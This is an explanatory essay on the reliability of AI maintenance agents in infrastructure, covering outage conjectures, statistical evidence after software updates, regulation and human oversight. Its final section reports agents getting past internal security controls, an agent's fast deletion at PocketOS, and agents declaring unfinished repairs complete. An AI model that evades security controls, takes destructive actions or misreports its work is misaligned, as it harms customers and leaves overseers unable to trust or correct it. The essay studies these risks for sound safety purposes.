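In 2017 Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, proposed an explanation for outages like these on his blog, Surfing Complexity. *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* predicts that once a system is reliable enough, most major incidents will involve either a manual intervention meant to deal with a minor incident or unexpected behaviour by a part whose main purpose is to improve reliability.

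Hochstein based this on three earlier AWS outages. In 2012, a program that monitored the health of storage servers had a memory leak. In 2015, healthy storage servers took themselves out of service. In 2017, an engineer investigating a slow billing system set off a much larger failure.

The conjecture is based on the argument that engineers make systems more reliable by adding features, and each feature makes the system more complicated. *Dijkstra never took a biology course* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) contrasts this with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's view that reliable software has to be simple. Hochstein accepts that simplicity helps in a single program but argues that it is not enough in a large system, which has to survive failures of its parts.

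Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed to the AWS outage of October 2025, all of them sensible precautions: duplicate Enactors, locks, clean-up, all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. Microsoft's case is similar, because the Teams switch and the automatic redistribution were both meant to keep services running.

The other cases fit less well. Cloudflare's size limit protected memory, and its permissions change was partly meant to improve reliability, but the product that failed was a security product. The FAA technician was doing planned work, not responding to an incident, although the flood spread over a backup line. Amazon says the Kiro disruption was small, and PocketOS was not known for exceptional reliability, so neither is the kind of case Hochstein had in mind.

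Maintenance agents may still matter to his argument. They are meant to improve reliability, and they do so by intervening in minor incidents, so they belong to both of his categories. An operator that gives an agent the authority to act adds another mechanism of the kind he warns about.

One weakness of the conjecture is that a large system would easily satisfy it even if reliability mechanisms were no more dangerous than other parts. Suppose 60% of a cloud service's parts exist for reliability, and a typical outage involves three parts chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them is a reliability mechanism is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. In Surfing Complexity's *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, Hochstein later described the post as speculation.

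A stricter test is whether the failure would have been smaller without the mechanism. The evidence is clearest for AWS, where the connection errors cleared after engineers turned off the automatic failover during the outage. Howard also said the DNS failure would have been brief if the missing rollback plan had not blocked later updates. At Microsoft, redistribution almost certainly enlarged the outage, since servers that had been working stalled only after they received other servers' traffic. The published accounts don't show whether the mechanisms at Cloudflare and the FAA made those failures larger.

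Even this test covers only the days when a mechanism did harm. Companies rarely publish a report when automation reroutes traffic around a broken server and nobody notices. Howard likewise said of his own work that customers don't see the fix that prevented a future event. In People Matters' *Over 80 pc of servers were down at peak of global outage*, Lamanna says that automatic rerouting "happens often" and normally makes the service resilient.

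Counting the unreported successes can reverse the conclusion. Suppose rerouting handles 1,000 server failures a year, each of which would otherwise cut off 1% of customers for an hour. This saves the average customer 10 hours of disruption a year. If rerouting also causes one 24-hour worldwide outage every ten years, that adds an average of 2.4 hours of disruption per customer a year. Rerouting would still be well worth having, but the public would read only about the outage. It would do more harm than good only if it handled fewer than 240 failures a year.

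Larger collections of incidents have the same gap. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, searched more than 10,000 public incident reports for automation-related terms and analysed 189 of them. People had to intervene in 75% of those incidents, which suggests that when automation is involved in a published incident, operators usually need people who can take over. The 75% is not a failure rate for automation in general, because a problem that automation solved alone would seldom lead to a report.

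The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Hochstein's, that reliability mechanisms can turn a local failure into a very large one. We can't tell from the published record whether they cause most major failures or whether systems would be better without them. Counting every hour of disruption equally, as the example does, also favours the mechanism, because a hospital may cope with several separate hours without email much more easily than with a whole day.

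Operators can keep a mechanism but limit what it can do. After the October outage, AWS decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Microsoft plans to make failure zones smaller and change how it redistributes traffic. In the rerouting example, a limit that cut the worldwide outage from 24 hours to 6 would save the average customer 1.8 hours a year, as long as it blocked fewer than 180 of the 1,000 useful reroutings. An operator can estimate how many it would block by checking its own records for past reroutings that would have exceeded the limit. No public outage report contains this figure.

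## How much trouble-free running is enough to trust an updated system?

Ruling out rare failures takes much longer than ruling out frequent ones. To show that a system fails less than once in a given interval, an operator has to run it for about three times that interval without a failure. Few AI maintenance systems stay unchanged for that long, so the trouble-free running needed after an update depends largely on how much of the old version's record still counts.

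### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate *λ*. The chance that it runs for a time *T* without failing is exp(−*λT*). This falls to 5% when *λT* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. After a quiet period of length *T*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

*λ* = 3/*T*

If the true failure rate were any higher, the system would have had more than a 95% chance of failing at least once in that time. Operators can calculate this bound without estimating how many faults the system has, unlike the *N*/(*eT*) bound on remaining faults.

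After one month without a failure, the operator can claim only that the system fails less than three times a month. To show a failure rate of at most one in ten years, the operator needs 30 years without a failure. If one failure occurs in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*T*, where *T* is the total running time, and the operator needs 47 years instead of 30.

The same rule works for separate decisions. If a model gets all *n* independent test cases right, its error rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 1,000 cases, that limit is 0.3%.

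Self-driving cars, for example, would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are safer than human drivers, according to a calculation cited in *Certified Control* (2021). Human drivers cause about one fatality per 100 million miles. Waymo claimed 20 million miles at the time. Even without a death, that distance would have shown only that the fatality rate was below 15 per 100 million miles, and only if the software had stayed the same throughout.

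### Updates restart the clock

On the strictest view, any update voids the earlier record, because even a small change can have a large effect. An operator with a single unit updated monthly could then never show that its failure rate was below three a month, even if it ran for ten years without a failure.

An operator can collect evidence faster by running a fleet of identical units. This table gives the lowest failure rate per unit that an operator could demonstrate before the next update if no unit fails.

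| Identical units | Monthly updates | Yearly updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One failure in 10 days | One failure in 4 months |
| 30 | One failure in 10 months | One failure in 10 years |
| 360 | One failure in 10 years | One failure in 120 years |

These figures apply only on the last day before the update. Halfway through the period, the demonstrated rate is twice as high.

The fleet figures also assume that each unit meets conditions independently of the others. That is reasonable for a fault triggered by a worn sensor in one pump, since 360 pumps give it 360 chances to appear in a month. But if the first hard freeze triggers the fault, running 360 pumps through June won't reveal it, and they may all fail together when the freeze comes. For triggers that the whole fleet shares, such as weather, peak demand or a supplier's outage, the bound after one month is still three failures a month,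 however many pumps are running. Microsoft's faulty fix ran worldwide for over three months before the conditions that triggered it coincided.

For each version, an operator can track total unit-hours for local triggers and total calendar time for shared ones. The operator should also record which conditions the version has been through, because a year without a severe storm provides no evidence about how the version handles one.

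### Why testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates

Some systems have much stricter targets than one failure in ten years. Littlewood and Strigini mention limits of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil aircraft equipment and less than one failure per trillion hours for a train's safety processor. Even at the aircraft limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

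They treat the problem with Bayesian statistics, which combines what an observer believed beforehand with what the test showed. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance that a system runs for a further time *t* after a quiet period *t*₀ is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a month without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of getting through the next month without one and a 1 in 13 chance of getting through the next year. It would need to run for a billion hours without a failure to have a 50% chance of running for a billion more.

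An observer with good reasons for optimism can start from a stronger belief, but then the test adds little. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but is willing to test it for only 1,000. The assessor essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

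One way they considered to speed this up is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experimental program, removing six faults cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to below 0.1%. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another option is to test faster than real time, which helps if the system makes few decisions. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to about 16 months. Many failure predictors make only a few decisions a day, and engineers can replay stored readings quickly. But 16 months of testing would require over 400 million realistic cases with known answers, and an operator that records ten failures a month has far fewer.

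Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. If two versions of a program each failed once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they failed together 1,000 times as often as that, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of passing without a joint failure.

Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this raises the limit on what testing can show. The doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, since the kinds of evidence available for a few lines of protection code are very different from those available for a national air traffic system.

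Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, but that measuring it is unlikely to be practical in every case. Ordinary maintenance decisions are often easier cases. If a missed warning costs a few thousand dollars, the operator doesn't need to show a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and a few months of records may be enough.

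### What evidence survives an update?

The supplier's record with earlier updates is one kind of evidence that still counts after a new update. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its uses so far. Starting from no information, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A supplier with 24 trouble-free monthly updates would have a 96% chance of another, but only a 68% chance of getting through the next 12. These figures are probably optimistic, because they assume that future updates are like the earlier ones.

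The old version's own record may also count if there is good reason to think that the new version is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much. They assume that both versions do the same job in the same environment, and that each has a fixed probability of failing on a demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act. An assessor then supplies two judgements:

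- how confident they are that the old version's failure probability is below some value
- how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one

Many sets of detailed beliefs are consistent with these two statements. The method, known as conservative Bayesian inference, finds the set that gives the worst result for the new version, so the assessor doesn't have to invent precise beliefs that the evidence can't support.

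Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse.

| Demands the new version has handled without failure | Worst-case chance that it fails on the next one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The initial 11% is the 10% doubt about the update plus the 1% doubt about the old version. If either doubt is justified, the assessor has not ruled out that the new version fails on every demand. Ten demands without a failure make that much less likely.

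The old version's record helps most just after the update, when the operator has little other evidence. After ten demands without a failure, and with no other information, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be about 26%. This bound is only roughly comparable to the expected value calculated using the old record, but the gap is very large. By 10,000 demands without a failure, the new version's record gives a bound of 0.03%, and the old record no longer adds anything.

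The new version's worst-case failure rate never falls below 0.1%, however long it runs. The assessor has said only that the old version's failure rate is at most 0.1% and that the new version is at least as good as the old, so both could have a failure rate of exactly 0.1%.

Stronger claims about the old version remove this floor. If the assessor is also 50% sure that the old version has no faults at all, the worst case after 10,000 clean demands falls to 0.0037%. That level of confidence might be fair for a short, carefully checked shutdown program, but it would be hard to defend for a learned model that has to tell sound pumps from failing ones when their readings overlap.

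Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old version's estimated reliability as the starting point for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. This looks cautious, but it can understate the risk of failure. In one of their examples, it would give an expected failure rate of about one in 112,000 after 100,000 demands without a failure, while the true worst case is one in 38,000.

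The shortcut is optimistic because an update can turn a bad system into a mediocre one. Tests would soon expose a system that failed once in 100 demands. If the update improved that to one failure in 30,000, the system would still be unreliable but could easily pass a long test.

### How confident can anyone be that an update is an improvement?

For a bug fix, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% confidence as a cautious figure, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. In the example above, lowering the confidence from 90% to 50% raises the worst case after ten clean demands from 0.51% to 2.8%, but makes little difference after 1,000.

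With a learned model, the operator also has to check what has improved. The retrained pump model described earlier made fewer errors overall but missed 15 more failures. An operator who looked only at its accuracy could call it "no worse", even though it had become worse at detecting the failures that matter most.

The same reasoning applies when unchanged software moves to a new setting. Littlewood and colleagues mention the guidance equipment from the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5 in the mistaken belief that the new conditions were no more demanding. A maintenance model with a good record at one water company carries the same risk when another company installs it.

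Some changes justify much more confidence. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives the example of adding an independent monitor that can trigger a safe shutdown. The updated system should fail dangerously only in situations where the old one also did. A small doubt remains, because adding safety equipment occasionally makes a system less safe.

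Their paper also shows that a longer record from the old version isn't always more useful. In one example, a company wants 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles. The company is already 90% confident that each version meets a target 100 times stricter, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old. Their formula gives these requirements, assuming no fatal events.

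| Miles driven by the old version | Miles needed from the new version |
|---|---|
| Old version not considered | 75.5 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

At first, the old version's record supports the new version. But after 10 billion clean miles, the old version is almost certainly excellent, which leaves little room for the new one to be better. The worst case is now that the update has made an excellent system worse, and the company has to drive further to rule that out. The problem arises partly because the claim that the new version is "no worse" doesn't limit how bad it could be if the claim is false.

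Most of the saving in this table comes from the company's initial confidence, so it is only real if that confidence is justified. With no prior beliefs, the rule of three would require 300 million miles. Being 90% sure at the start that a very strict target has been met reduces that to 75.5 million, even before the old version's record is counted.

### Applying this to machine learning

Researchers have applied these methods to self-driving cars partly because such cars depend on learned components. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that people generally expect those components to improve as the vehicle gains experience. It also suggests that a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, gives a firmer basis for confidence because it can work without machine learning and so be checked by conventional methods.

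A water company could separate its software in a similar way. The model that predicts pump failures might change every month, while a small program that stops a pump at a dangerous pressure stays the same for years. The program's operating record would still count after each model update, as long as the update didn't change the situations in which the program has to act. With 30 pumps, the program could collect 30 unit-years of operation in a year.

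*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes more recent work on vehicles that keep changing. One approach, "confidence bootstrapping", ties each stage of a rollout to a cautious estimate of the chance that the next period will pass without a failure. Early stages limit the possible harm, and the evidence from them justifies a wider release.

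The rule of three shows why the stages should grow gradually. If a new version runs on ten units for a week without failing, the operator has 70 unit-days of evidence and an upper bound of 3/70 failures per unit-day. At that bound, expanding to 50 units would risk up to about two failures a day, and going straight to 1,000 would risk up to about 43.

This research still mostly covers vehicles and protection systems, whose failures are usually easy to recognise. A maintenance model is harder to assess because repairs hide whether its warnings were right. Operators need a way to count the model's failures before they can claim it has run without any.

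### What regulators accept as evidence

Industrial safety rules vary widely in how much weight they give an old version's record. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, is among the strictest. According to Salako and colleagues, it accepts a record of past use only if the system and the conditions are identical. They consider this too harsh, because small changes rarely cause a large loss of reliability. The standard also recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

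French railway law instead requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent" to what it was before. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires many new medical devices to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, under its 510(k) process. Littlewood and colleagues point out that neither rule defines in statistical terms how sure the assessor has to be.

For medical AI, the FDA can also authorise a predetermined change control plan under a 2022 law. In its 2024 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, explain how it will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. An update that does not meet the agreed test criteria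 should not be released, and a change outside the plan may need a new review.

The plan's main advantage is that the manufacturer sets the criteria before seeing the results. Infrastructure operators could write the same arrangement into supplier contracts, even where no regulator requires it.

The EU AI Act of 2024 also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. As adopted, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. It gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. A model that only schedules routine greasing probably would not qualify.

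A provider, usually the company that developed the system, must assess a high-risk system before release and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial. An operator that makes a substantial modification itself takes on the provider's legal duties, and retraining a purchased model could count as such a modification.

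This scheme works poorly when a hosted language model changes silently. A provider that builds a maintenance agent on someone else's model can't document a change it doesn't know about, even though that change could affect whether the agent complies.

The Act requires providers to test against measures and probability thresholds that they set in advance. For critical infrastructure, the provider normally assesses the system itself, without an outside body. The provider must keep monitoring the system after release. If the system continues to learn, the provider must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs distort later inputs, a risk similar to the mislabelled repairs described earlier.

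These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the critical infrastructure category and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. A system already in service when the duties begin comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so an update could bring it within the law.

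| Rule | When a change needs new evidence | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, on past use | After any change to the system or its conditions | A record from an identical system in identical conditions |
| French railway law | When the system changes | A case that safety is at least equivalent |
| FDA change plan | For every update, with a possible new review if it falls outside the plan | Tests against criteria agreed in advance |
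| EU AI Act | After a substantial modification | The provider's assessment, including tests against thresholds set in advance |

Neither the FDA plan nor the EU AI Act sets a minimum period of trouble-free running. Their tests can work well for common errors, because 3,000 correct answers are enough to show an error rate below one in 1,000. They are much weaker for a dangerous failure with only a few recorded examples.

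According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s never allowed assessors to assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, however good its record. A plant that needed greater safety than that had to get it from separate protection equipment.

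## What can human supervisors be expected to catch?

Operators often rely on a person to catch the failures that testing can't rule out. People do catch errors that automated checks miss, but they get worse at it as the system improves, because they have fewer errors to find and less practice dealing with them.

### The hardest work with the least practice

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. In a process plant, people are usually left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

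Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has spent years only monitoring the system may have become inexperienced again. Because operators take over when something is already wrong, they need more skill than usual.

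Knowledge fades in the same way. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that the next generation of supervisors would never have learned how.

Suppose eight engineers share 400 incidents a year, or 50 each. If a maintenance agent resolves 90% of the incidents, each engineer handles only the five a year that the agent couldn't resolve. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the most investment in training people.

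She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Neither can teach people about faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies. Written procedures can't cover such faults either, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her argument to training, procedures and design, each of which can add to the problem it is meant to solve.

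### Do experts lose skill when they use AI?

Recent evidence from medicine is mixed. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

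Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study can't prove that AI caused the drop, because the researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, other trends over time and changes in the patient mix as possible explanations. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the association, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

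Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Scientific American quotes the researchers as suggesting that regular AI use can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. If that is the explanation, reminders might help more than retraining.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after they stopped using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their before-and-after change was close to zero.

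The two results conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors is wide enough to include a fall to about 23%. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden some loss. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that confirming the effect will take more research.

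Maintenance staff could lose more skill than the Polish doctors did. The doctors still examined patients without AI on some days, while an engineer whose agent handles most incidents might go months without diagnosing one alone.

### Why people stop checking

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has worked well for a long time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that it occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. An operator creates these conditions when it installs an agent and gives the agent's supervisor other duties to fill the spare time.

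Removing the other duties doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. She concluded that plants need automatic alarms for rare events, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making people log readings doesn't guarantee attention either, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

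Rare errors are hard to catch even for someone who never gets tired. Suppose an engineer reviews an agent's proposed repairs and gives each one a suspicion score. Sound proposals score 0 on average and bad ones score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If a share *p* of proposals are bad, the engineer will make the fewest mistakes by objecting only to scores above

1 + ½ ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]

At that score, a proposal is equally likely to be sound or bad. As bad proposals become rarer, a suspicious-looking proposal is more likely to be sound, so the engineer needs stronger evidence before objecting.

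| Bad proposals | Score needed to object | Bad proposals caught | Bad proposals missed per 10,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 793 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 539 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 90 |

When the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the number of missed errors falls only sixfold. At the lower rate, the reviewer catches only 10 of the 100 bad proposals in every 10,000, so the review adds little to what the agent achieves alone.

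An operator can ask the engineer to be more suspicious. If a missed error is 19 times as bad as a needless objection, the best threshold at a 1% error rate drops to about 1.8. The engineer then catches 57 of the 100 bad proposals but also objects to about 340 sound ones. Managers have to tolerate those objections, or the engineer will soon learn not to make them.

Another remedy is to add known bad proposals to the review queue, with software that blocks any the engineer approves. This exposes the engineer to errors more often and measures how many they catch. Bainbridge warned against artificial failures because they would make operators distrust the system, so staff should know that the queue contains test cases and learn afterwards which ones they were. Handing the task back to people periodically also helps. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*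 describes this as a well-established way to prevent complacency and reproduces the effect in a computer model.

### More automation, worse takeovers

Presentation slides hosted by NASA summarise a common view among researchers that the more a system automates, the more it helps when it works and the greater the problems when it fails. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested this. For each experiment, it ranked the versions of the system by how much they automated and by how well people performed with them, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means that it always got worse.

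| | Automation working | After a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments with data | +0.51 | −0.34 |
| Experiments that moved from analysing information to choosing actions | +0.68 | −0.90 |

Performance seems to fall most sharply when the system starts choosing what to do as well as working out what is happening. This would favour an agent that diagnoses a fault and leaves the choice of repair to an engineer. But most of the experiments used students, and the correlation of −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments. The correlations also show how consistently performance changed, not by how much, so an operator can't use them to estimate how many more failures to expect.

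Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. Their objection is a good reason not to treat the numbers as a design rule, but a weaker reason to dismiss the direction of the effect, which fits Bainbridge's observations in real plants.

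According to the NASA slides, a system that shows people what it is doing and why could reduce the problems while keeping the benefits. The meta-analysis found no benefit from better displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

### Approving, watching and answering calls

"Human oversight" can mean approving each of an agent's actions, monitoring the agent with the power to stop it, or responding when it reports that it can't complete a task. These jobs require different amounts of time and different information.

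| Role | Time the person needs | Information the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Enough to check the diagnosis before anything changes, often several minutes | The original readings, the causes the agent ruled out, the expected effect and how to undo the action |
| Watching, with power to stop | Enough to notice a problem and stop the agent before the harm becomes permanent | A live list of actions, readings from separate sensors, limits set in advance and what will happen after a stop |
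| Answering a call | Travel or login time, plus perhaps 15 to 30 minutes to understand the situation | The first symptoms, every change the agent made, the current state and what the agent has not checked |

**Approval** works when there are few actions and little urgency. Deutsche Telekom's agent took just over 100 actions in its first month, or three to four a day, so an engineer could have spent 20 minutes on each. At 200 actions a day, one engineer working an eight-hour shift would have less than two and a half minutes for each.

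A proper check can take nearly as long as making the decision. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. She also argues that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it must use methods and work at a pace they can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. If an agent shows the engineer only its conclusion and an approval button, the engineer is left to judge whether the conclusion sounds plausible.

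For a sample of incidents, the operator can ask the engineer to choose a repair before seeing the agent's proposal. This gives the engineer practice and shows how often the engineer and the agent disagree. The system also has to enforce approval, or engineers can skip it, as they did in the Kiro case.

A human watching the system can prevent harm only if it develops slowly enough. The PocketOS deletion was too fast for anyone to stop. Even in slower failures, such as the AWS and Cloudflare outages, the watcher often has to act before anyone understands the cause. It is more realistic to give the watcher simple rules, such as stopping the agent after a second failed repair or when pressure leaves a set range. Software should apply these rules where it can, because people lose concentration after half an hour.

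Supervisors also need to see how hard the system is working. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. For example, if a water main is leaking, an agent might keep pressure normal by running the pumps faster. Someone watching only the pressure would see nothing wrong until the pumps reached maximum speed.

**Answering a call** is the least demanding job on most days, but it becomes the hardest during an incident. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer who joins halfway through an incident has had no such preparation, and the agent may already have changed the system several times.

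The agent's deadline for calling an engineer should therefore depend on how long the equipment can keep running. Suppose a telephone exchange has 60 minutes of battery power. If an engineer needs 10 minutes to log in, 25 to understand the situation and 10 to fix it, the agent has to call within 15 minutes, even if it has another promising fix to try. It should also stop making changes once the engineer takes over. If a failure can cause serious harm within seconds, a human can't take over in time. Bainbridge thought that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

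### Should agents respond first?

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that software companies should have agents, not engineers, respond first to every incident. Companies set alert thresholds high because waking an engineer is a burden. Running an agent is much less of one, so an agent could investigate thousands of weak signals, such as a 3% rise in delays, before they turned into outages. It would close false alarms with an explanation and prepare fixes for engineers to approve, or in some cases apply them automatically. It would call a person only for a new kind of problem, and would assemble the evidence first. Tane is building a company around this idea.

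Hochstein (2026) replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects that some teams will follow Tane's advice and that agents will resolve many incidents. He also expects that one day an agent will face a problem it can't handle, try to repair it anyway and make it worse. People would join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had done since. They might even have to work against the agent as it kept trying new repairs.

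Hochstein's evidence that agents behave unexpectedly is an OpenAI talk about security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents got past internal security controls. These incidents show that agents can pursue a goal by means no colleague would consider reasonable, but not how often a maintenance agent would do so.

Much of the dispute between Tane and Hochstein is about whether an agent can recognise a problem it can't handle. Tane's design requires that it can. The test results so far favour Hochstein, since agents often declared incomplete repairs finished, and an agent that thinks it has succeeded has no reason to call for help. Tane could reply that newer models will judge their own work better, or that separate software can decide when to call for help. The second reply is stronger, because a time limit or a pressure gauge doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

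Tane proposes a two-week trial in which an agent with read-only access investigates a team's noisiest alert and posts its findings before any engineer looks at the alert. The team counts how often an engineer finds something the agent missed. This is an easy and safe way to test whether an agent can handle routine false alarms, but it can't settle the disagreement, because the noisiest alert is the least likely to signal a new problem and a read-only agent can't make an incident worse. Engineers who read the agent's findings first may also just agree with them, so they should record their own conclusions before reading the agent's.

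The incident Hochstein fears could be rare and still outweigh the benefits. Suppose an agent shortens each incident by 20 minutes, and a typical incident affects 1% of customers. The agent then saves the average customer 12 seconds per incident. If a failed repair sometimes adds 10 hours to an outage that affects everyone, the agent does more good than harm only if this happens less than once in 3,000 incidents. By the rule of three, showing that with 95% confidence would take 9,000 incidents without such a failure, or more than 22 years for a company with 400 incidents a year.

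One terrible incident or a few quiet years at one company therefore wouldn't settle whether Tane or Hochstein is right. Companies would have to pool their records, including those of incidents that agents resolved without trouble. The most useful comparison would randomly assign similar incidents to an agent or an engineer first and measure the total disruption to customers in each group. For incidents that the agent failed to resolve, the records should show whether it called for help on its own, how long it waited, and whether the service had worsened in the meantime.

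Tests could answer part of the question sooner. Researchers could give an agent faults it can't repair with its tools, then count how often it stops and calls someone before doing damage. If it did so in all of 300 varied tests, they could be 95% confident that its failure rate on faults of that kind is below 1%. Engineers could then handle some of the test incidents from the start and others after the agent had tried and failed. The difference in repair times would measure how much harder the agent's attempts had made their job.

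## How should operators prepare for failures nobody foresaw?

An operator can plan for losing each system it depends on, without having to foresee every cause. A water company could lose its data network to a bad router, an oversized file or a cut cable. In each case it has to keep the pumps running without the network, so one plan covers all three causes and others nobody has thought of.

### Planning from consequences

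For a water company that uses a maintenance agent, the plan might start like this:

| Loss | How service continues | What the company needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| One pump | A standby pump takes over | A spare that has not received the same update |
| The data network | Local controllers hold safe settings | Controllers that work alone, and radios for crews |
| The agent, or the hosted model behind it | Fixed rules and engineers take over | A tested way to turn the agent off, and current written procedures |
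| Reliable sensor readings | Crews take readings by hand | Separate gauges and people who know how to use them |

For each loss, the company compares the time before harm begins with the time its response takes. If a reservoir holds 12 hours of water and crews need 4 hours to start pumping by hand, they have 8 hours to spare. If they need 15 hours, the company has to store more water or train more crews, whatever the cause of the failure.

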